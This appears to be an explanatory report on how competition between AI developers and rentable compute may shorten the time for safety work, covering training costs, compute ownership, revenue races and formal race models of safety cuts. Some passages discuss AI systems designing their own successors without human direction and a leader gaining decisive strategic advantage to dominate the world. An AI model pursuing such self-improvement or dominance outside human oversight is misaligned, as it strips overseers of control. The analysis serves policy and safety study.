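# Competition between AI developers, rented computing power and the time left for safety work

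## The worry and what it assumes

Some researchers, and some of the people who run AI companies, worry that competition between developers will produce powerful AI before anyone has made it safe. A developer is a company or group that trains its own AI models. Powerful AI means AI that matches or exceeds experts at most intellectual work; artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a common name for much the same thing. The reasoning is mostly economic. The first developer to build powerful AI stands to gain a great deal, so developers hurry, which leaves less effort for safety. Newcomers can join in without building a data centre by renting compute, the computing work that goes into training or running AI, and each newcomer gives the leaders another reason to hurry. Yildirim (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* that by September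 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, were themselves calling for a slower pace.

### How developers build a frontier model

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. Building one starts with pretraining, in which the developer runs an enormous amount of text through a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the parameters so that the network predicts the next word a little better. The resulting base model has learned a lot from the text but is a poor assistant.

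The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as solving a mathematics problem or writing a piece of software, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program shifts the parameters towards whatever scored well. This stage alone can produce large gains. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on a single base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months drew its gains only from this later training. After training, staff test the model for ability and danger, and the company releases it. The released model uses compute every time somebody gives it work, a process the industry calls inference.

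Engineers count compute in arithmetic operations or in hours of chip time, and a simple formula turns one into the other and then into money:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × share of that peak in actual use × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, apply it to an Nvidia chip with a peak of about 10^15 operations per second. They assume that the chip runs at 15 to 35 per cent of its peak during pretraining and that each chip-hour costs between $1.50 and $3. At 25 per cent of peak and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^25 operations takes about 11 million chip-hours and costs about $22 million. Reinforcement learning uses a smaller share of each chip's peak, because the model spends much of the time producing attempts.

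The final training runs of released models account for the smaller part of what AI developers spend on computing power for research and development. Denain and Wu, who work with Epoch AI, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on such computing in 2024, and only about a tenth of it on final runs. The rest went on experiments, generating artificial training data and models that were never released. Stock-market filings gave rare figures for two much smaller Chinese developers. MiniMax spent about 23 per cent of its $141 million on final runs, and Z.ai about 12 per cent of its $216 million. This split matters for the worry because a follower who can see which ideas worked at the frontier might skip much of the experimenting. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with that, but Z.ai's is not. Denain and Wu leave the question open because they have figures for only three companies, with wide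 margins of error.

Inference competes with training for chips. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, while Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference. Companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute, so outsiders know little about how much goes to pretraining and how much to reinforcement learning in a current frontier model.

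### Who owns the chips and who rents them

Cloud compute is computing power that a customer rents, by the hour or by contract, from the company that owns the data centre. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Two of the most prominent developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, own almost none of the compute they use.

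The table gives estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) for the five developers with the most compute. The unit is the H100-equivalent, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would offer the same computing capacity. The information on suppliers comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents (90% range) | Main owner of the chips |
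|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Google, its parent |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Amazon and Google; SpaceX and CoreWeave as well from 2026 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Meta, its parent |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | SpaceX, its parent |

These five were still the main Western developers in late 2026. China's main developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai, which work with far less computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' combined share of the world's leading AI chips at just over 5 per cent. MiniMax rents all of its research compute.

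Firms that rent out computing power often compete with the developers who rent it. Google develops its own frontier models and rents chips to Anthropic, and SpaceX now rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google. Renting can also be expensive and require long commitments, so a large developer is only loosely in the same market as a start-up that hires a few hundred chips for a month. OpenAI reportedly gets most of its compute through long contracts, its capacity grew about seventeenfold in two years, and it has committed to spending some $50 billion on compute in 2026. Drawing on Anthropic's filing for a share sale, Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company also plans to set up its own data centres.

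Plenty of compute is outside the leaders' control, though. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world total at the end of 2025. Much of the rest runs things like recommendation systems, or serves smaller developers and other cloud customers.

### What safety work involves

Safety work is the research, testing and safeguards meant to keep a model from causing serious harm or escaping its developer's control. It includes alignment research, which aims to make a model pursue the goals its developer intends and to check whether it does. It also includes tests for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a pathogen, and a good deal of ordinary security engineering. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring,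 lists the safeguards the company set up around Astra, a model with very strong cyberattack abilities: isolated test environments, limits on its access to networks and tools, stronger protection for its parameters, and more monitoring.

With more money, a developer can hire more safety researchers and give them more chips. Shortening the time the work takes is harder, because the steps depend on one another. Researchers cannot test a model that does not exist yet, and when a test turns up a fault, they have to fix it and test again. OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. If that is right, much of the work cannot start until such models exist, however large the budget.

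Outside checks add their own delays. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes letting four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) examine the company's models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Such visits need an agreed scope, a secure place to work and rules about what the assessors may publish. In *Our principles* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, makes a broader case for time, arguing that society has to meet each level of AI capability, understand it and adapt before the next, and that companies cannot do this on society's behalf.

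There are few good figures on how long safety work takes, but there is some testimony on whether it takes long enough to delay a product. Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI board's safety and security committee, told a court that the committee had twice formally asked to delay a model, and that its requests for more information had slowed others. Not For Private Gain, which reports the testimony, notes that the public does not know when or why.

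### The four links

The worry is a chain of claims:

1. Being first to powerful AI pays so well that developers hurry.
2. Rivalry draws people, compute and time away from safety work and into speed.
3. Rentable compute brings in more rivals and shortens the leaders' lead, meaning how far they are ahead in capability or in months.
4. Powerful AI therefore arrives before the safety work is done.

Any of these assumptions can be false while the others are true. Being first could bring only modest gains if followers catch up quickly and customers switch to them. A developer under pressure could keep funding safety work because a disaster would ruin the company. Renters could enter the market but stay so far behind that the leaders ignore them. Even if everyone hurries, the safety work could still finish in time, because it proves easier than people feared or because the last steps to powerful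 AI prove harder. If each assumption has an 80% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is about 40%.

The bad outcome could also happen without this chain of causes. A single developer with no rivals could build powerful AI carelessly, or take great care and still misjudge its precautions. Evidence that safety work is behind schedule is therefore not by itself evidence that competition caused the delay, let alone that rented chips did.

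Another difficulty with the final claim is that neither of the two dates it compares is precise. OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", so people can disagree about when AGI has arrived. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, leaders at OpenAI were already invoking AGI's arrival when they released GPT-6 Astra in 2026.

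The date on which safety work is "done" is vaguer still, because there is no agreed test for it. A developer's safety framework is its published rules on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold, but these rules can be incomplete, and meeting them may not be enough for release. OpenAI's framework left the safeguards for its highest level of risk to a later update, and *Not For Private Gain* points out that the company placed Astra at that level for cyber operations before it had written them. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the board's safety committee may halt a release even where the company's thresholds would allow it.

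Two insiders quoted by Axios say that the safety work is unfinished. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in 2026 that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said that his company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. These are opinions, but both men know the work from the inside, and saying this does little for their employers' commercial interests.

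### Where the worry came from, and what OpenAI promised

*Racing to the precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman at the University of Oxford, was an early formal version of the worry. It presents a mathematical model of teams that skimp on safety to finish first. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the wider argument about the dangers of advanced AI to general readers. In 2018 OpenAI, then a nonprofit research organisation, made a commitment in response to the fear of a race.

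In the Charter's section on long-term safety, OpenAI says it is concerned about late-stage AGI development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate ...". It therefore commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to AGI before it does. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

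Those sentences leave OpenAI to judge whether a rival shares its values, takes safety seriously and is close enough to building AGI. The next part of the Charter says that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence on how AGI affects society. A company that believes this has a reason to keep competing even when its promise to stop and assist a rival applies.

The promise formally still stood in 2026, although OpenAI did not mention the Charter when it proposed to restructure its business in December 2024. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise the nonprofit, restored it in October 2025 as a condition of allowing the restructuring. California's agreement requires the new company to publish the Charter as the principles it will use. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025)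 goes a little further and lists the use of those principles among the company's commitments. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) treats this as renewing the promise to stop and assist, but not as legally binding the company, because the promise is missing from its certificate of incorporation.

In April 2026, Altman published a new set of principles with no promise to step aside, an omission that Euronews (2026) noted. The closest they come is an expectation that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it proceeds. This is a looser commitment, because OpenAI could collaborate in this way while still competing. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026 with the clause unchanged, and the company has not publicly withdrawn it. In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI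 to confirm that it remains committed to the clause and to describe how it has prepared to act on it.

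## What a developer gains by being first

A developer that reaches a capability before its rivals can gain customers, the data they produce, recruits, investment, and revenue that buys more compute. Besides these commercial gains, there may be a strategic one, based on the idea that AI could speed up AI research so much that a lead of a few months becomes lasting. A gain that rivals can match within weeks is a poor reason to hurry, so each gain should be judged by whether it makes the next lead easier to win.

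### Customers, revenue and compute

A developer with the best model can make its lead last commercially. The model attracts customers, their payments buy compute, and the developer uses the compute to train a better model, which attracts more customers. Investors who see this happening add their own money.

Anthropic's growth in 2026 looks a lot like this loop. It took in nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 and then $11.5 billion in a single quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). In the third quarter it made about $17 billion, compared with OpenAI's $10 billion. When it listed on the Nasdaq in November, it raised about $119.5 billion at a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). About $26 billion of that came from Google, Microsoft,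 Nvidia and other companies that make chips or own data centres, so some of Anthropic's suppliers are now paying for its expansion.

The loop should have worked for OpenAI first, because it had the better-known product and still has 1.2 billion weekly users. But Anthropic passed it in valuation in May, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026), and in revenue in the second quarter. *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, nearly 20 per cent below its target. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits Anthropic's rise largely to its early focus on business customers, but warns that this lead "could be fleeting" too, because Google was planning to raise $80 billion for its own data centres.

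Investors also keep backing developers that are behind. OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). It was struggling to raise the rest of a $20 billion round, so falling behind makes money harder to get, but a company in that position can still afford to compete.

It is harder to tell whether customers stay. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst's note for investors, makes the best case that they do. According to the note, leads on benchmarks (standard tests of ability) fade within six to twelve months, but large companies have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into the systems they use to test and release software and to prove that they follow regulations. Replacing the model would not undo that integration. Anthropic also told investors that its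 existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier.

Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, found that models no more than six months old bring in over 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue. The company grew 45 per cent during the third quarter alone, but this was slower than before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed the slowdown mostly to users disliking several of Anthropic's models while being impressed by OpenAI's Astra.

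Neither set of figures is decisive. Azhar's figure does not show that customers would leave for a rival, because even locked-in customers would move to their supplier's newest model. The ninefold growth came in a year when businesses everywhere were using more AI, so it is weak evidence of what those customers would do if a competitor had a clearly better model for a year. The slow third quarter is closer to a real test, and it suggests that at least some spending shifts to better models within months.

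Usage data could lock in a lead in a similar way. Users' requests and corrections show a developer where its model fails, and staff can turn those failures into new training tasks. Companies publish little about how much this helps. OpenAI lost the revenue lead despite having the larger consumer audience, so quantity alone is not enough. Data from programmers at work may be more valuable than casual conversation. Rivals can also pose as customers. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that three Chinese developers used some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models for distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

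The remaining commercial gain is an advantage in recruiting. A leader with plenty of cash and a rising share price can outbid others for the best researchers, who then help it stay ahead. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic's competitors offer top engineers eight- or nine-figure pay. Such high pay suggests that developers think a few people make a large difference. But researchers who change employers take what they know with them, and Arbel and Tokson count poaching among the main ways that ideas spread.

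### How long leads last at the top

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale, so it can be used to measure a developer's lead. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on its release on 9 November 2026, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI had found that the top score was rising by about 14 points a year, which makes a five-point lead equal to around four months of ordinary progress. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Fable 5.2 about a week later, because OpenAI already had the model nearly ready.

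The two companies were even closer before that. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 164. Another Epoch AI publication gives Astra 169, so a gap of two or three points doesn't mean much.

Which developer is ahead also depends on the work. Lee found that Astra led in mathematics and Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, by 167 to 164. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested new models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering, and Fable 5.2 was capable but expensive. A bank and a software company could reasonably buy from different developers.

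Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, argue that we should expect this closeness because AI development has no end point and knowledge about it leaks. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first prominent model to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release alone showed everyone that the approach worked, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later.

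They acknowledge that some technologies are harder to copy. A few countries and companies have kept their lead in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines for decades, because the advantage lies in factories, capital and manufacturing skill that nobody can copy from a paper. Frontier AI may be moving in that direction. Anthropic had committed to spend $900.9 billion on infrastructure by the time it listed, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). A competitor can't build data centres on that scale in the four months it can take to copy an idea.

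Another limit of public scores is that they cover only models outsiders can use. In spring 2026 Anthropic described its Mythos model as too powerful for public release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message*. A developer that keeps its best model for its own research could be further ahead than outsiders know, which matters most if the model is good at AI research.

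### Could AI-run research make a lead grow?

Recursive self-improvement is AI doing a growing share of the research that produces the next AI. In its full form, AI systems design, build and train their own successors without people directing each step (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this full form "closing the loop" and treats it as a future stage. At present, AI agents run code and hand hours of work to other agents. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing for its share sale as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve it.

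A little arithmetic shows how the loop could enlarge a lead. Suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed, so that progress comes only from better methods. Call the number of times the methods double in efficiency, for each doubling of all the research done so far, *r*. The next doubling then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one. The AI researchers, having become twice as efficient, work twice as fast. So:

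time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

Progress speeds up when *r* is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. If *r* is 2 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes about 8.5 months and the third 6. If *r* is 0.5, the second takes 24 months and the third 48.

If a rival follows the same path six months behind, the developer's lead is about half a doubling at the start. With *r* at 2, the lead grows to a full doubling by month 26 and more than one and a half by month 34, although the rival is still six months behind. With *r* at 0.5, it shrinks to about a fifth of a doubling by month 36. Whether the lead grows therefore depends on *r*, which researchers can try to estimate. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, concluded from past gains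 in efficiency that *r* could well be above 1.

Arbel and Tokson doubt that it is, since diminishing returns are normal in technology. They add that competitors would soon catch up once their own systems entered the same cycle. But the example above shows that if *r* is high, a rival that enters the cycle still falls further behind in capability. It catches up only if it copies the leader's methods, has more compute, or the leader runs into some limit.

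The most likely limit is compute. Researchers have to test ideas by training models, and a million AI researchers sharing the same chips would spend most of their time waiting to use them. Denain and Wu's estimate that only about a tenth of OpenAI's 2024 research compute went to final training runs is consistent with this, since much of the rest went to experiments. If experiments limit the pace of research, progress depends on the supply of chips, and leads between developers with similar numbers of chips stay small. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had about the same number at the end of 2025, within the margin of error. Arbel and Tokson extend the argument to factories and electricity, which software cannot produce by itself.

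Those who expect leads to grow can reasonably reply that better researchers get more out of each experiment, because they choose it more carefully, run it on a smaller model and stop it early if it is failing. Every improvement in efficiency also lets the same chips run more experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far research labour can replace compute, using data on four leading developers. Labour replaced compute easily in one version of their analysis, but hardly at all in another that accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments. The data available in 2025 were not enough to show which version was right.

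Later events have not settled the question either. By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its own products, up from a few per cent in early 2025. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, put the chance that a model fully trains its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60 per cent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). But when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, which is mostly research on AI, none met the standard that the organisation expects of its employees. Writing code is also only part of research. If having AI write most of its code gave a company a growing lead, we would expect Anthropic to have one, yet OpenAI drew level with it within about a week in November. This is weak evidence against growing leads, because Anthropic itself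 says that its models do not yet develop their successors on their own.

### Decisive strategic advantage

The largest gain a developer could make by being first is what Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, called a decisive strategic advantage, a position so superior, in technology or otherwise, that whoever holds it could dominate the world completely. The argument is that AI able to improve itself could open a large gap in capability, which would give the leader weapons, cyberattacks, inventions or economic growth that nobody else could match. The leader could then stop others from ever catching up. The lead would have to stay wide only until the leader had done this, so the quick catching-up of 2026 does not refute the argument.

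Arbel and Tokson's objection is about countries, but it applies to companies too. They argue that the only way to win permanently is to disable the competitor by conquering it, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it into permanent submission. Even very advanced AI might not make that possible against a nuclear power, because many nuclear weapons are not connected to any network. A threatened country might also strike before the leader was ready. If the leader were a company, its own government could take control of the technology long before the company could use it against anyone.

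They concede that superintelligence could bring enormous strategic advantages, but argue that building it before anyone can align it would be reckless. That is a reason not to want those advantages, but it doesn't cast doubt on whether they exist. The dispute is about how wide the gap would become and how long it would last, both of which depend on the value of *r* and the limits on compute.

### Why believing in the prize is enough

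A developer does not need to be sure of any of this to hurry. Suppose its managers see a 20 per cent chance that being first brings a lasting prize worth $5 trillion, and think that hurrying raises their chance of being first by five percentage points. Hurrying is then worth $50 billion to them (0.2 × 0.05 × $5 trillion), so they have reason to hurry even if the prize later turns out not to exist. These figures are invented. For comparison, OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026.

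Investors add to the pressure because they have already paid prices that assume success. *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history* (Collins, 2026) reports that the company has described to them a market of more than $30 trillion and spending that "may seem irresponsibly large at first glance". Anthropic's $900.9 billion of infrastructure commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026, so it has to keep growing fast to pay for them. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) argues that developers across the industry need steadily better models to justify their valuations and have to outpace competitors to earn back what they spend.

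Going public also creates deadlines. According to Tech Brew's *Anthropic’s opening bid*, companies in the same field tend to go public in clusters, and the later ones tend to do worse. OpenAI plans to go public in 2027. In December 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, told staff to put near-term revenue ahead of user numbers and to plan for six months instead of two years, because "two years is an eternity in AI". Pressure to earn revenue is not quite the same as pressure to reach powerful AI, but Brockman also promised to keep investing to stay at the frontier.

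Anthropic has some protection from its shareholders. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company that the founders control holds 50.1 per cent of the general vote, and the board must weigh profit against the public benefit of developing AI responsibly. The founders can therefore resist investors who want the company to move faster. Anthropic must still honour its contracts for compute, however, and Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down how much the company would give up for safety.

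Belief also spreads from one competitor to the next. Arbel and Tokson compare the AI race to a security dilemma, in which one country arms for defence, its neighbour sees a threat and arms too, and each then has proof that it was right to worry. Mills quotes President Trump making the kind of statement they have in mind: "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" Developers can interpret each other's spending in the same way. A manager who doubts that self-improvement will work still sees rivals hiring and building for it, and investors following them. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*, for example, mentions a start-up called Recursive Superintelligence that raised $650 million.

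Each change of leader in 2026 is evidence against a lasting commercial advantage. But someone who believes the decisive gain will come only when AI runs the research can accept all of that evidence and still want to get there first, so experience corrects this belief slowly.

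## How rivalry lowers the safety a developer chooses

*Racing to the precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, explains why a developer that wants to be first might cut its safety work, rather than only hire more people and buy more chips. Economists have modelled firms racing for a patent since the late 1970s, and the paper's method has its roots in that work. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also builds on the patent-race models. The AI models add a disaster that a careless winner inflicts on everybody.

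### How the model works

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, which covers its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so:

score = *c* − *s*

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability *s*, the winning team's safety level, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

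A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. The term *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's safe success. When *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. When μ is high, teams tend to differ so much in capability that skimping on safety rarely changes who wins, but when μ is low, it can decide the race. The model's equilibrium is a set of choices in which no team gains by changing only its own choice. Teams could reach it gradually, each cutting its precautions slightly in response to the others.

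### Two teams that know each other's capability

Suppose that there are two teams and both know how far ahead the leader is. The leader chooses safety *s*. To overtake, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − lead. It then wins, and its expected payoff is its chance of avoiding a disaster, which is also just below *s* − lead. If it stays back, the leader wins and the follower expects (1 − *e*) × *s*. So the follower stays back as long as:

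(1 − *e*) × *s* ≥ *s* − lead, which simplifies to *s* ≤ lead ÷ *e*

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, *e*, or 1 if the lead is larger than *e*.

With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20 per cent. The follower could overtake only by setting its own safety below 0.4, and its expected payoff would then be no more than the 0.4 it expects from staying behind. If the leader chose 0.9, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.5 and would prefer that to the payoff of 0.45 from staying behind. With a lead of only 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent.

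*Racing to the precipice* (2013) gives the same formula and the same reason for it, which is that beyond that point the follower's gain from winning would not make up for the extra risk. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) presents a more general model of races between states, of which the 2013 result is a limiting case. It also derives the follower's safety level, which is (1 − *e*) times the leader's. In the example with a lead of 0.4, the follower's safety level is also 0.4. The two scores are then equal, so the leader would lose the race if it were any more cautious.

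The more capable team wins in equilibrium and would also win if both teams chose complete safety, so the risk they take does not change which team wins. With a lead of 0.1, complete safety would give the leader a payoff of 1 and the follower 0.5, compared with expected payoffs of 0.2 and 0.1 from racing. Both would gain from an agreement to choose complete safety, but each would then be tempted to break it.

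These numbers are hard to apply to real companies. A lead of 0.1 means that the follower could close the gap by giving up a tenth of the distance between complete safety and none, and nobody knows how to convert a lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index into that unit. Qualitatively, the model implies that small leads are dangerous when the rivals know about them, and leads among the top developers have been small.

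### What enmity measures

Enmity is how much worse losing is than winning, as a share of how much worse disaster is than winning. It need not involve hostility. The size of the prize affects the model through enmity. A company that could stay profitable in second place has low enmity. If losing the race would bankrupt a company, its shareholders may lose about as much from a rival's success as from a disaster, so its enmity is close to 1. Huge spending commitments push a company's enmity towards 1. Enmity is low for a manager who thinks a disaster could kill everyone, because that would be much worse than coming second.

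Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, include the harm from a disaster directly in their model. Two states choose between pausing and racing, and if a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent risk of disaster. The harm from disaster can exceed the value of victory, which they present as a change from the 2013 model. The change is smaller than it seems, because making disaster worse has the same effect as lowering enmity. For example, if the winner takes everything and a disaster is twice as bad as victory is good, enmity on the 2013 scale is one third.

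The all-or-nothing choice makes more difference. Roussel and colleagues consider two amounts of luck. With the smaller amount, two evenly matched states and the same loss from a disaster, each state expects a payoff of 0.5 if both pause. A state that breaks the pause expects 0.45, so neither breaks it. If both race, each expects about 0.13, but a state that paused alone would expect −0.06, so neither stops. Either situation can therefore last, and which one the states end up in depends on whether they trust each other.

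A state would break this pause if racing carried a risk of 5 per cent instead of 15, because it would then expect a payoff of 0.53. A state that would refuse a large cut in safety may therefore accept a small one. The 2013 model allows cuts of any size, which is a large part of why its teams reduce safety so much. Companies are probably closer to this model, since they can shorten a round of testing by a week without announcing it.

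Sharing the prize also lowers enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by every developer to give away part of any enormous profit if it wins. Suppose that developers pledge half, and that they regard money going to good causes as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. The paper's formula then cuts an enmity of 0.5 to about 0.31. With a lead of 0.1, the leader's safety rises from 0.2 to 0.32, but a disaster is still more likely than not. The pledge works only if developers believe that a winner with enormous new power would honour it.

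### More teams and more knowledge

*Racing to the precipice* also gives formulas for the average risk of disaster before any team's capability is drawn at random. They cover teams that know nobody's capability (even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster for some sample values.

| μ | Enmity | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
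|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on its gap over the second-best team, and that gap is likely to be smaller with five teams than with two. An exception occurs when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to win against four others.

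In this model, the race is always safest when teams know nothing about their positions. A team without this knowledge can't tell whether cutting safety would win it the race or only add risk to a race it would have won anyway. Once it knows that a rival is just behind, it can see that it would lose the race if it were a little more cautious.

A secret race, where teams know only their own capability, can be safer or more dangerous than an open race, where they know everyone's, depending on the other parameters. In the secret race, the winner takes risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. In the open race, the winner takes risks if the top two teams are close in capability. As μ rises, the chance that all teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that the top two are close, so the open race becomes more dangerous than the secret one. When μ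 and enmity are both low, the open race can be safer, as in the first row of the table.

The 2013 paper described complete ignorance as close to the real situation, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. That description fits less well in 2026, when outsiders rank new models within days of release, but developers still know little about the models their rivals keep for internal use.

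### When luck helps decide the winner

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, which Emery-Xu and colleagues add with a number *m*, called decisiveness. A team's odds of winning are *e*^(*m* × its lead in score), where *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. At an *m* of 6, a score lead of 0.1 gives a 65 per cent chance of winning. As *m* rises without limit, the effect of luck disappears and the model approaches the 2013 one.

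Without luck, two exactly level rivals that know they are level choose no safety at all, and disaster is certain. When luck also affects who wins, cutting corners no longer guarantees victory, so each rival gains less from it and chooses a safety level of 2 ÷ (*m* × enmity), up to a maximum of 1. For an *m* of 6 and enmity of 0.5, that is about 0.67, so the chance of disaster is one in three. At the same enmity, both choose complete safety if *m* is 4 or less.

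Luck also weakens the case for secrecy. In simulations with an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the open race was riskier than the secret one only when *m* was above about 6. Below that, publishing capabilities made the race safer. As luck mattered more, rivals that could see they were level became more careful, and did so quickly. In the secret race, weak states kept taking risks because they feared being behind.

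The paper's historical example is the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly in response. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Reliable information might have prevented much of that race. But the paper also describes the opposite case, in which the public launch of Sputnik showed the United States that it was behind in space and made it hurry. A few chosen cases can't show which effect is more common, and these two are better evidence about speed than about safety.

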